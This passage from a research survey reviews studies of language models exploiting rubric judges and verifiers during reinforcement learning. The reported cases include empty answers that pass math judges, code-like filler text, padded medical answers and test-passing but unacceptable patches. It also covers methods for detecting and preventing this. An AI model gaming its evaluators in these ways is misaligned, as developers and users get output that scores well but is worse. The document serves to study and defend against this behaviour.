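Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and it began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency with an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds in an unsuccessful one. Exploitation began by step 116 in the three settings with ratios above 0.9, but only after step 450 in the two with ratios below 0.6, both of which involved self-praise. When a feature accompanies good work, training reinforces both together, and the feature becomes common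 enough for the bonus to influence training. The study covered only six settings, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

A feature that is hard to produce spreads more slowly after the policy has found it. When asked for each feature directly, the untrained model produced the fixed layout 66 percent of the time and each of the others at least 95 percent of the time. The layout was the only feature whose use grew slowly once exploitation had begun.

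Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a prediction that a developer can make before training. They studied judges that compare a mathematical answer with a reference answer, and 14 kinds of empty response that such judges sometimes accept, among them bare symbols and stock opening phrases. They call the product of two rates the pattern's exposure:

exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

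Suppose a training step contains 256 answers. A pattern that appears in 2 percent of them and passes the judge 60 percent of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5 percent and passes 90 percent of the time earns about one. The model should learn the first pattern sooner, even though the judge passes the second at a higher rate.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main training runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Testing the judge alone can therefore misidentify which weakness a model will exploit first, and even which judge is more vulnerable. Of two related judges, the one that was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9 percent, compared with 93.3) was exploited in all three of its runs on hard questions, and the other in only one.

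Exploitation happened only on hard questions. Training scores each answer relative to its group, so when only one of eight answers passes, it scores about +2.6, whereas when six of the eight pass, each scores about +0.6. On a hard question, an empty answer that fools the judge may be the only one to pass, so training reinforces it strongly.

The main limitation is that Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy these patterns first. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained any of them, and models that weren't taught them never exploited the judge in 300 steps. The prediction also covers only the first pattern the policy adopts. In several runs, the policy later switched to another pattern that the judge accepted more often.

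Researchers can also use CHERRL to test methods for detecting exploitation during training. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training logs, compares early answers with late ones and estimates when exploitation began. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. A simpler monitor, which judged samples from 16 evenly spaced steps separately, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison does not measure false alarms.

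### Giving the judge less to decide

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that nobody set up deliberately. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which agents use simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. Its verifier checks each action that changes something against a correct sequence of actions written by people. Code checks exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language-model judge assesses free text, such as the wording of the reply.

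When the team used an early version of this verifier for training, the policy learned to exploit the judge on search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user. It filled the message with increasingly complicated text that resembled program code and contained no useful information, and the judge accepted it. The team then added a check on the message's style that did not depend on the task, which stopped the exploitation in later experiments. The paper does not report how often the trick had worked or how long those experiments ran.

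Splitting the checks between code and the judge made the verifier much more accurate. On 450 runs labelled by people, 99 percent of the runs it passed were real successes, compared with 53 percent when the same language model checked everything by itself. However, the agents in those runs were attempting the benchmark normally and had not trained against the verifier, so the 99 percent figure does not show how well it resists exploitation.

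The access-control experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues gives some support for limiting the judge to a narrow role. Their language-model judge only had to identify which factors an explanation cited, and a formula did the rest of the scoring. This judge trained a model about as well as the exact rewards did. Many rubric criteria, however, cannot be reduced to such a simple question.

### Hiding part of the rubric

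Many rubrics include generic criteria such as "well organised". Once a policy finds a layout that satisfies one, it earns credit for that layout on every question and at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a random part of each rubric at each step, usually 30 to 50 percent of the criteria, and calculating the reward from the rest. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only when that criterion is not hidden, while a generally better answer scores well on almost any selection.

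The method must use the same selection of criteria to score all the answers to a question, or one answer could score higher than another merely because its criteria were easier. It always keeps at least three criteria. The judge still marks the full rubric in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging.

The researchers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, then graded their answers to test questions with different rubrics. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72 percent. The table shows Sonnet's scores for that model size, in percent.

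| Criteria hidden | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would produce a far better model than continuing to step 600 with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers cannot tell where the peak is, and a stopping signal such as the self-internalization gap may be more useful than dropout.

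The science results are more convincing than the medical ones, with gains of 2.1 to 7.0 points at all three model sizes. The largest medical gain was 3.0 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 26.2 with dropout and 23.2 without. That gain is doubtful because a second dropout run with the same settings scored 23.1. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every other setting only once. Hiding 60 percent of the criteria took the medical score slightly below that of ordinary training, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

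Rubrics often repeat a requirement, which weakens dropout. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a one-in-two chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group together, so the requirement disappears half the time. In the paper's comparisons, Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but the 2.8 comes from comparing it with the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs. It scored 1.1 points lower than the stronger run.

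Neither version changes the wording of the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training, and other methods rewrite criteria as the model improves.

### Whether reference judges share the same blind spots

Most of this evidence depends on the stronger models used as reference judges being right where the training judge is wrong. If an answer exploits a weakness that the training judge and the reference judges share, the reference judges accept it too, and the exploitation rate doesn't count it. Mahmoud and colleagues say that they cannot rule this out. Shared weaknesses also complicate the comparison between their training judges, because a judge could have a low exploitation rate either by making fewer mistakes or by making the same ones as the reference judges.

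Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, *r*, into a number of independent votes:

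effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × *r*)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. With the same correlation, a panel of three would be equivalent to about 1.7. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes, but these recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the task was not rubric grading, so the exact figures may not apply to current rubric judges, but they show that a unanimous verdict from several models is weaker evidence than it looks.

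Judges also favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that software could check, so the right verdict was known. When asked whether a program would pass a particular test, GPT-5 was right 97 percent of the time. Yet it was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failing program it had written itself as one written by an unrelated model. Most judges showed a much smaller bias, and a five-model panel reduced the bias but did not remove it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, having a rubric made little difference. Judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than other judges did with a rubric, and 1.26 places higher without one. This bias is unlikely to explain Mahmoud and colleagues' results, because their policy was a Qwen model and none of their judges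 were, but it would matter to a developer that trains a model with a judge from the same family.

Comparison with human experts is the best check available. Mahmoud and colleagues had medical and science experts mark about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They measured each judge's agreement with the experts by macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally and has a maximum of 100. The reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 80, and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this measure, the strong training judge was as good as the reference judges, and the weak one was only moderately worse.

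Counting a criterion as failed only when all three reference judges rejected it gave almost the same agreement with the experts, 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, this rule would have missed many of the failures the experts saw, which would have lowered the agreement. The three judges were probably making mostly the same decisions, including the ones the experts disagreed with. Some of those disagreements may come from the experts' own inconsistency, since human graders agree with one another to about the same degree.

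The experts marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, models from 2023 that had not trained against any of these judges. The comparison therefore shows how well the reference judges assess ordinary answers, but not how well they assess answers from a policy that has learned over hundreds of training steps what a judge will accept.

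## High scores for work that people would not use

A rubric can miss what matters to readers even when the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this fault in the medical model they had trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B was the stronger of their two training judges, and its scores had stayed close to those of the reference judges.

### Judges with and without the rubric

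The researchers collected the model's answers to 500 medical questions before and after training. The three reference judges compared each pair of answers with and without the question's rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they did not.

The judges without the rubric also rated every answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. These are the averages:

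| Dimension | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved completeness and nothing else, and all three judges agreed on the direction of the changes.

The overall rating falls less when a stronger judge supplies the reward during training. In a comparison of all four training runs, it fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the rubrics.

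### Why the rubrics reward longer answers

Their explanation is that most criteria check whether an answer contains something. They used a language model to sort the 12,956 criteria in the 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward including content, such as a particular fact, a list of three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. This imbalance is understandable because an expert can list the facts that belong in an answer but not all the ways an answer might mislead or ramble.

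The invented rubric for the council's bus report also favors added content. Eight of its ten points are for content, and two are for not including an unsourced figure. An agent that adds three pages on charging standards loses no points and may meet another criterion.

The medical model changed as this explanation predicts. By weight, it met 42.5 percent of the presence criteria, up from 27.6 percent, and 49.6 percent of the other criteria, down from 51.6 percent. The largest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a stock sentence can often satisfy. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

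Mahmoud and colleagues also followed each question through eight stages of training and compared each answer with the average for that question, so that differences in difficulty between questions did not distort the result. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was not correlated with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come mostly from the extra claims, but a patient who acts on the whole answer is still exposed to them.

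This evidence is correlational. A direct test would train a second model on rubrics that put more weight on errors and padding, which the researchers leave to future work. The preferences also come from language models, and no doctor or patient compared the two sets of answers.

The judges without the rubric also had criteria. They were instructed to rate conciseness and relevance, to count false claims, and to score a response that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions favour the original model's shorter answers, and a reader who values completeness might have chosen differently. The 78.4 percent is best read as the judgment of strong judges who had been told to watch for padding.

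The effect was much weaker on HealthBench, where the overall rating without a rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The answers also grew less, from 2,067 characters to 3,444, which is a likelier reason for the smaller fall than the one Mahmoud and colleagues suggest. They connect it with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which 22.5 percent of the weight is on checks for errors or unwanted content. Those rubrics cannot explain it, because neither the training nor the judges who gave these ratings used them. The model's HealthBench score rose over the same training, so answers that these judges rated slightly lower scored higher on rubrics written by physicians.

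### Patches that passed the tests

Software offers a better test of usefulness, because researchers can ask the people who would have to maintain the code. For a study published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all of which supply tasks to SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-generated patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and nearly all of the patches had passed its tests. The patches came from five models dating from mid-2024 to September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

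The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

Maintainers differ in taste and sometimes change their minds, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68 percent of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment.

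The models passed the tests on about 56 percent of the issues on average. A 24-point gap therefore means that maintainers would have rejected a little under half of the passing patches, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good work by models as often as good work by people. It also depends on a small sample of 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points.

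Acceptance may seem too strict a measure, since it treats a patch that needs one small correction the same as a useless one. METR also asked how close each patch was to something the maintainer would merge. When every patch at least 80 percent of the way there was counted, scores were still only roughly half as high as the tests gave. About 85 percent of the human patches met that standard.

### Why maintainers turned patches down

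The reasons fall into three main groups. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own. Others fixed the problem but broke something else. The rest worked, but their code was poor, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. More tests might have caught the first two faults, but testing a program's behaviour does little to detect poor code.

The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that had not solved the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many issues that had previously failed the tests failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on this measure.

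METR calls its evidence that the gap was growing weak, and it is hard to draw a conclusion from it. Test scores rose by 9.6 points a year more than acceptance did, with a standard error of 5.5, but that estimate is based on five models. When METR included only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

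The models had one attempt at each issue, whereas a human contributor would normally read the review and revise. So METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Other conditions favoured the models. The maintainers overlooked missing tests, and METR removed leftover debugging files before the review. All five models are now more than a year old, so the 24 points describe the agents of 2024 and 2025 and should not be applied to current ones.

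### Whether overly strict tests explain the gap

METR assumed that maintainers would have refused every patch that failed the tests. If the tests reject many good patches, the study understates how much acceptable work the models did. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue.

OpenAI's audit of the benchmark seems to contradict METR's assumption, because it found serious faults in more than half of the tasks it covered. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the whole benchmark was flawed. The audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, but failing patches are concentrated in those tasks, so the audit is more relevant to the assumption than its sampling might suggest.

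A sample of 27 issues is too small to settle the matter, because one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19 percent. If maintainers would have accepted 19 percent of the failing patches, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12. At the observed rate of 3.7 percent, it would shrink by only 2 or 3 points. The 19 percent figure is probably too high, because a faulty test can also reject bad patches. For example, a patch that fails for using the wrong function name may also contain code that a maintainer would send back.

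One of METR's results does not depend on the assumption. Maintainers accepted a little under 40 percent of the model-written patches that passed the tests, compared with 68 percent of the human-written patches that passed.

### Full marks for spelling

Rubrics for writing can produce a similar gap even when no model has been trained against them. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examined the scores of 30 Korean argumentative essays, six written by school students and 24 by four language models from 2024 or earlier. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature marked each essay out of 100 using a 16-criterion rubric.

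The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' 53.44, a lead of 18.35. Two criteria, correct spelling and a register that suits the genre, accounted for 8.19 points of that lead, or 44.7 percent. Readers gave the models the maximum mark for spelling in all 72 cases and for register in 70 of 72. The students had the highest average for creative content and natural Korean phrasing, and tied with one model for creative expression.

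Without the two formal criteria, the models still lead by about 10 points across the other 14. But it is hard to tell from the total what the rubric would reward next. If every essay gets full marks on a criterion, that criterion cannot distinguish a good AI essay from a dull one and would provide no signal in training.

Giving creativity more weight would not be a simple fix, because the readers agreed less about creativity than about the total score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of the three readers' average was 0.82 for the total score, 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. The criteria that readers applied consistently were often the ones that no longer distinguished between the essays.

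The total scores also did not show whether an essay suited its purpose. The researchers who generated the essays had told the models to write at primary, middle or high-school level. Students' scores rose by 21.5 points from the lowest level to the highest, but the models' scores did not rise steadily. If a rubric has no criterion for school level, an essay far too polished for a ten-year-old would still earn high marks.

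The sample is small, with two student essays per level. The readers had also helped write the rubric after seeing which earlier essays came from models, and they guessed the source of each essay while marking it. Park and Han therefore present the study as an analysis of one rubric. It shows how a total score can mislead, but it doesn't support a general comparison of AI and student writing.

### Documentation that leaves the reader stuck

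*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on maintaining documentation for software users. Each of the 292 tasks starts with a change to a program or a reported gap in its documentation. The agent should update the documentation in 205 tasks and leave it alone in the other 87.

In an audit of 1,267 updates, 6.1 percent contained invented content, while 45.5 percent omitted a step, decision or check that readers needed to complete their task. One agent correctly explained how to select an older version of a component but not why anyone would want to. A rubric that checked only whether the setting appeared in the documentation would have passed the update.

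Unlike the formula that gave a blank page 0.2, the scoring rules give no credit for avoiding prohibited items. Each requirement met adds a point, and each prohibition broken subtracts one. The score is the total divided by the number of requirements that apply, with a minimum of zero. An update with a critical defect, such as an unsafe instruction, can score at most 60 out of 100, however many minor criteria it meets.

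Liu and colleagues also count unnecessary documentation updates as failures, and this changes which agent looks best. On tasks that needed an update, GPT-5.5 had the second-highest quality score of the seven agents. But it left the documentation alone in only 10 of the 35 cases that needed no update, and it came last on the combined score. The labels for those 35 cases are less certain than the others, because some are based only on nobody having updated the documentation within 90 days.

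Padding inside a necessary update is harder to catch. When Liu and colleagues asked a judge in general terms to flag coherent prose that conveyed little, it flagged 3.2 percent of the updates. When a second prompt asked for updates with at least two specific patterns, such as redundant paraphrases, needless explanations and excessive bullet points, the judge flagged 7.6 percent. It may also have flagged some good writing, so neither figure is a reliable rate. The difference suggests that a judge can overlook padding until its instructions describe it. That would fit the medical study, where the judges who found the answers bloated were the ones told to look for bloat.

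The rubrics tended to be longer than the ones maintainers wrote. Some maintainers wanted comprehensive documentation, while others wanted a short, simple path. The benchmark weights its non-critical criteria equally, so its scores may favour fuller documentation than some projects want. Two of its authors work for a company that builds documentation agents.

### A catalogue of misleading benchmarks

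Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that such gaps are systematic rather than isolated faults in particular benchmarks. They list 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law, although the list's caption gives the number as 24 and the text refers to both 25 and 28.

An automatic essay grader gave good marks to incoherent essays from a program built to generate nonsense. In one study, about 40 percent of the programs that GitHub Copilot completed had a known type of security weakness, which tests of correct output did not reveal.

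However, the catalogue is weak evidence about current AI agents. Roughly half of the cases involve other kinds of system, including hospital alarms and a score for predicting reoffending, and a few are conjectures. For example, the entry on AI summaries bases its claim that they plausibly harm learning on memory research from 2006 and 2011. According to the entry for a sepsis alert, an outside check found reasonable performance, but according to the main text, the alert missed 67 percent of cases. Mondal and Bhardwaj also selected cases in which a benchmark had misled people and did not count the benchmarks that predicted usefulness well, so the list shows that the problem occurs in many fields but not how common it is.

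### Acceptance and time to finish

Acceptance is the most direct measure of usefulness, but it can be too harsh. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of patches that their own projects had merged.

People may also accept work that falls short because they don't check every claim made for it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster. When the researchers measured the speed, 18 changes met their standard for a real improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown maintainers whether the speed had improved. Outside an experiment, reviewers also know who submitted the work, which may sway them.

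Time to finish measures how much labour the agent saves. It should cover all the work needed to make the output fit to use, including attempts that people abandon. Suppose a council officer would need five hours to write the bus report without help. The officer tries an agent on ten such reports. Six drafts need an hour of corrections each. The officer abandons the other four after two hours each and writes those reports from scratch. The six successes average one hour per report, a saving of 80 percent. Over all ten reports, the average is 3.4 hours, a saving of 32 percent.

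Studies of public software projects often have data only on successes. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) calculates time to acceptance only for changes that maintainers accepted, and it records each change's status on a single date. Changes still under review on that date have no acceptance time, so the calculation tends to leave out the slowest cases.

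Evaluations also need to compare work done with AI to work done without it. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though leading models at the time could complete 40 to 52 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The result is old, but it shows that models can score respectably on a benchmark and still slow people down.

### Rework and later outcomes

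Some faults appear only after people have accepted the work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written code changes that maintainers had merged, and compared them with human changes in the same projects. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of a later fix. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Little about a change at the time of merging indicated that it would need a fix.

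Measuring rework misses defects that nobody notices. Code that thousands of people use gets more bug reports than code that nobody runs, so a count of fixes can make the unused code look better. The count also depends on what qualifies as rework. In this study, the same agent made 69.6 percent of the fixes to its own changes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) counted every later modification instead and found that people made most of them.

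The same paper shows that a measure of later outcomes can easily depend on the method. Earlier studies disagreed about whether agents' code goes unchanged for longer than human code. Rahman and colleagues analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged changes in 88 defensible ways. For Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, 15 of the 22 analyses across projects showed that its code was modified sooner when every line was treated as independent evidence. But one edit can alter hundreds of lines in a project at once. When the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than would be expected by chance, and comparisons within the same project showed no difference.

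Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more analyses than chance would explain. An average over all agents would hide this. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) likewise found that several measures of quality and maintenance differed more between agents than between agents and people. Code may last because it is good or because people are afraid to change it, so even a clear result would be open to interpretation.

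Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring how an AI system changes what a person can do, as well as the work itself. The result depends on the comparison. Comparing an officer who has the agent's bus report with one without it measures assistance. Comparing the officer's unaided skill before and after a year of using the agent measures lasting change. One comparison could show a benefit and the other a harm. Their example of a coding assistant that helps senior engineers and harms junior ones is hypothetical.

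The council wants buses that complete their routes in January, and later outcomes come closest to measuring that. But these outcomes are known last and depend on much besides the report, such as the weather and the council's budget. In all the studies of merged code, people also chose which jobs to give to agents, and those jobs may have been easier or less important than the ones they kept. A developer can reduce this selection bias by randomly assigning comparable tasks to people with and without the agent, hiding from reviewers whether the agent was used, and counting abandoned attempts.

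## Rubrics that are rewritten as the model improves

Later outcomes arrive too late to steer a training run, but developers can change the rubric while the run is under way. They have reason to do so because the policy develops faults that the rubric does not cover, and criteria that once separated good answers from bad ones no longer do.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first reason with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that mentions this earns full marks even if it adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Such remarks may appear only once training is under way.

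### When every answer earns the same score

Suppose the council's rubric is worth 10 points, and a policy late in training writes eight bus reports that each earn 9. Each score equals the group's average, so the policy learns nothing from these reports.

The developer then adds a criterion worth 2 points, and four of the reports meet it. Those four now score 11 out of 12, or 0.917, and the other four score 9 out of 12, or 0.75. The average is 0.833 and the standard deviation is 0.083, so each of the first four counts for +1 and each of the others for −1, which restores the training signal.

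When answers are otherwise tied, a trivial criterion affects the update about as much as an important one. If the new criterion were worth 0.2 points instead of 2, the scores would be 0.902 and 0.882, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation would again give +1 and −1.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in alternating blocks of fixed length, first as the policy and then as the writer of its own rubrics. Rewriting the rubrics on this schedule did not preserve the training signal, which disappears when all the answers to a question receive the same score. This happened for 32 percent of 100 test prompts at step 200, 27 to 29 percent from step 400 to step 800, and 44 percent by step 1,000.

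A tie does not call for a new criterion if the eight reports are nearly identical. Rubric Dropout cannot break a tie between answers that all meet the same criteria, because hiding some of those criteria leaves their scores equal.

### Adding criteria by comparing pairs of answers

Online Rubrics Elicitation starts from a human-written rubric and adds to it at every training step. For each question, the method collects eight answers from the current policy and eight from a comparison model, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. The language model o3-mini reads the answers in pairs and lists differences that the rubric does not cover. It turns each difference into a criterion with a positive weight, then merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.

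The human-written criteria never change. Rezaei and colleagues use o3-mini to write the other criteria and do not train it, so it has no reward to maximize. They instruct it to base every criterion on something in one of the two answers and to look for what distinguishes real help from gaming.

The researchers compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One used the human-written rubric alone, one added criteria that o3-mini drew from single answers, and one added criteria from pairs of answers, with the previous step's policy as the comparison model.

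| Test | Human rubric only | Plus criteria from single answers | Plus criteria from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| Expert science and maths questions, human-written rubrics | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 46.4 | 48.1 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 28.0 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.4 | 51.1 | 56.5 |
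| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 36.2 | 33.6 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 79.9 | 78.3 | 80.5 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a model to compare answers with those of another system, while GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K have known answers in science and school mathematics. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 after adjusting for length, so much of it probably came from longer answers. Comparing pairs was barely better than reading single answers on the two tests with human-written rubrics, but clearly better on most of the others.

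### Training a rubric writer against the policy

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer as well as the policy. Both use the same base model, each with its own set of added weights. At every step, the policy writes several answers to a question and the writer produces several rubrics for that question. A judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer under every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score.

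The writer's reward is the average of four parts:

- **Separation** is the standard deviation of the scores that the rubric gives to the answers.
- **Variety** is the average difference in meaning between the rubric's criteria.
- **Alignment** is the judge's rating of how closely the rubric resembles one prepared in advance.
- **Improvement** is how many points an answer gains, on the prepared rubric, after the policy revises it with the new rubric in hand.

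The judge and the prepared rubrics stay fixed. The training questions and their prepared rubrics, which physicians wrote, came from HealthBench. On 1,000 difficult held-out HealthBench questions, the 4-billion-parameter model earned 36.6 percent of the available points, compared with 27.8 percent for a model trained on the physicians' rubrics alone. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the scores were 42.3 and 38.3 percent.

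This result is surprising because the test was also graded with physicians' rubrics, which should have favored the model trained directly on such rubrics. Ding and colleagues report that even an untrained rubric writer beat the fixed rubrics, and suggest that a policy learns more easily from criteria written by its own base model. Another possible reason is that their policy's reward was averaged over several rubrics per question, which gives a steadier signal than a single rubric does. In either case, some of the gain does not come from the rubrics evolving.

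Results in the same paper cast doubt on Online Rubrics Elicitation, which Ding and colleagues tested as a rival to their own method. The larger model scored 37.7 percent after training with it, slightly less than with the fixed rubrics. The smaller model scored only 8.0 percent, down from 22.5 percent before training. Ding and colleagues may not have implemented the rival method as well as possible, and they ran each experiment only once, but the method's gains evidently depend on the setting.

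### Rewriting only when the signal weakens

Chen and colleagues designed RACE to avoid rewriting rubrics that still work. RACE checks how much the scores differ within each group of answers. If they differ enough, it trains the policy on the group. If the scores are nearly equal, it skips the group when the answers are also nearly the same. When the answers differ, it treats the rubric as having failed and stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers.

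Rubric training begins when groups with high, nearly equal scores have made up a large enough share of recent steps. It ends when the writer stops improving. The writer then produces new rubrics for the stored pairs, and a small frozen judge scores both answers under each one:

writer's reward = new score gap ÷ old score gap, limited to between −1 and 1

The formula treats any old gap below 0.05 as 0.05. Suppose the old rubric scored two answers 0.92 and 0.90, and the new one scores them 0.92 and 0.88. The new gap is 0.04, and the writer earns 0.8. If the new rubric instead puts the second answer ahead by 0.04, the writer earns −0.8. The method needs no human labels or prepared rubrics.

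After 500 policy updates, the model averaged 73.0 percent across eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.0 percent for a model trained on fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1. The gains ranged from 0.2 points on GSM8K to 4.6 on AGI-Eval, a collection of human exam questions. Timing seems to matter, because a version of RACE that switched every 50 steps averaged 71.3 percent. The benchmarks have known answers, so the gains could not have come from answers that merely please a judge. But they are weak evidence of performance on reports and other open-ended work, for which developers need rubrics most.

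### Testing a revision before using it

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method that revises rubrics before training in a loop much like the one that hardens test programs. An attacking model writes a deliberately faulty answer that meets every criterion. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the capital. If a separate judge confirms that the fault is real and serious, a repair model rewrites the rubric. The software keeps the new version only if the faulty answer loses points and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. None of these models earns a reward. The loop ends after seven rounds, or sooner if attacks stop producing changes, and the rubric then stays fixed throughout training.

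The team tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1 percent of the time, up from 70.1 percent before repair. Most of this gain depended on concrete attacks, since the figure was 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible faults.

The researchers then trained three small models and tested them on BiGGen-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, they beat unrepaired rubrics by 6.2 points for the weakest model but only 0.7 for the strongest.

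An attack before training can expose only the faults the attacker thinks of. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead tests revisions during training, on answers the policy has just written. Every five steps, a model proposes several changes, and the software scores the same stored answers under the current system and each proposal. It adopts a proposal only if it removes undeserved credit from faulty answers, preserves credit for sound ones, and still distinguishes between answers to the same question.

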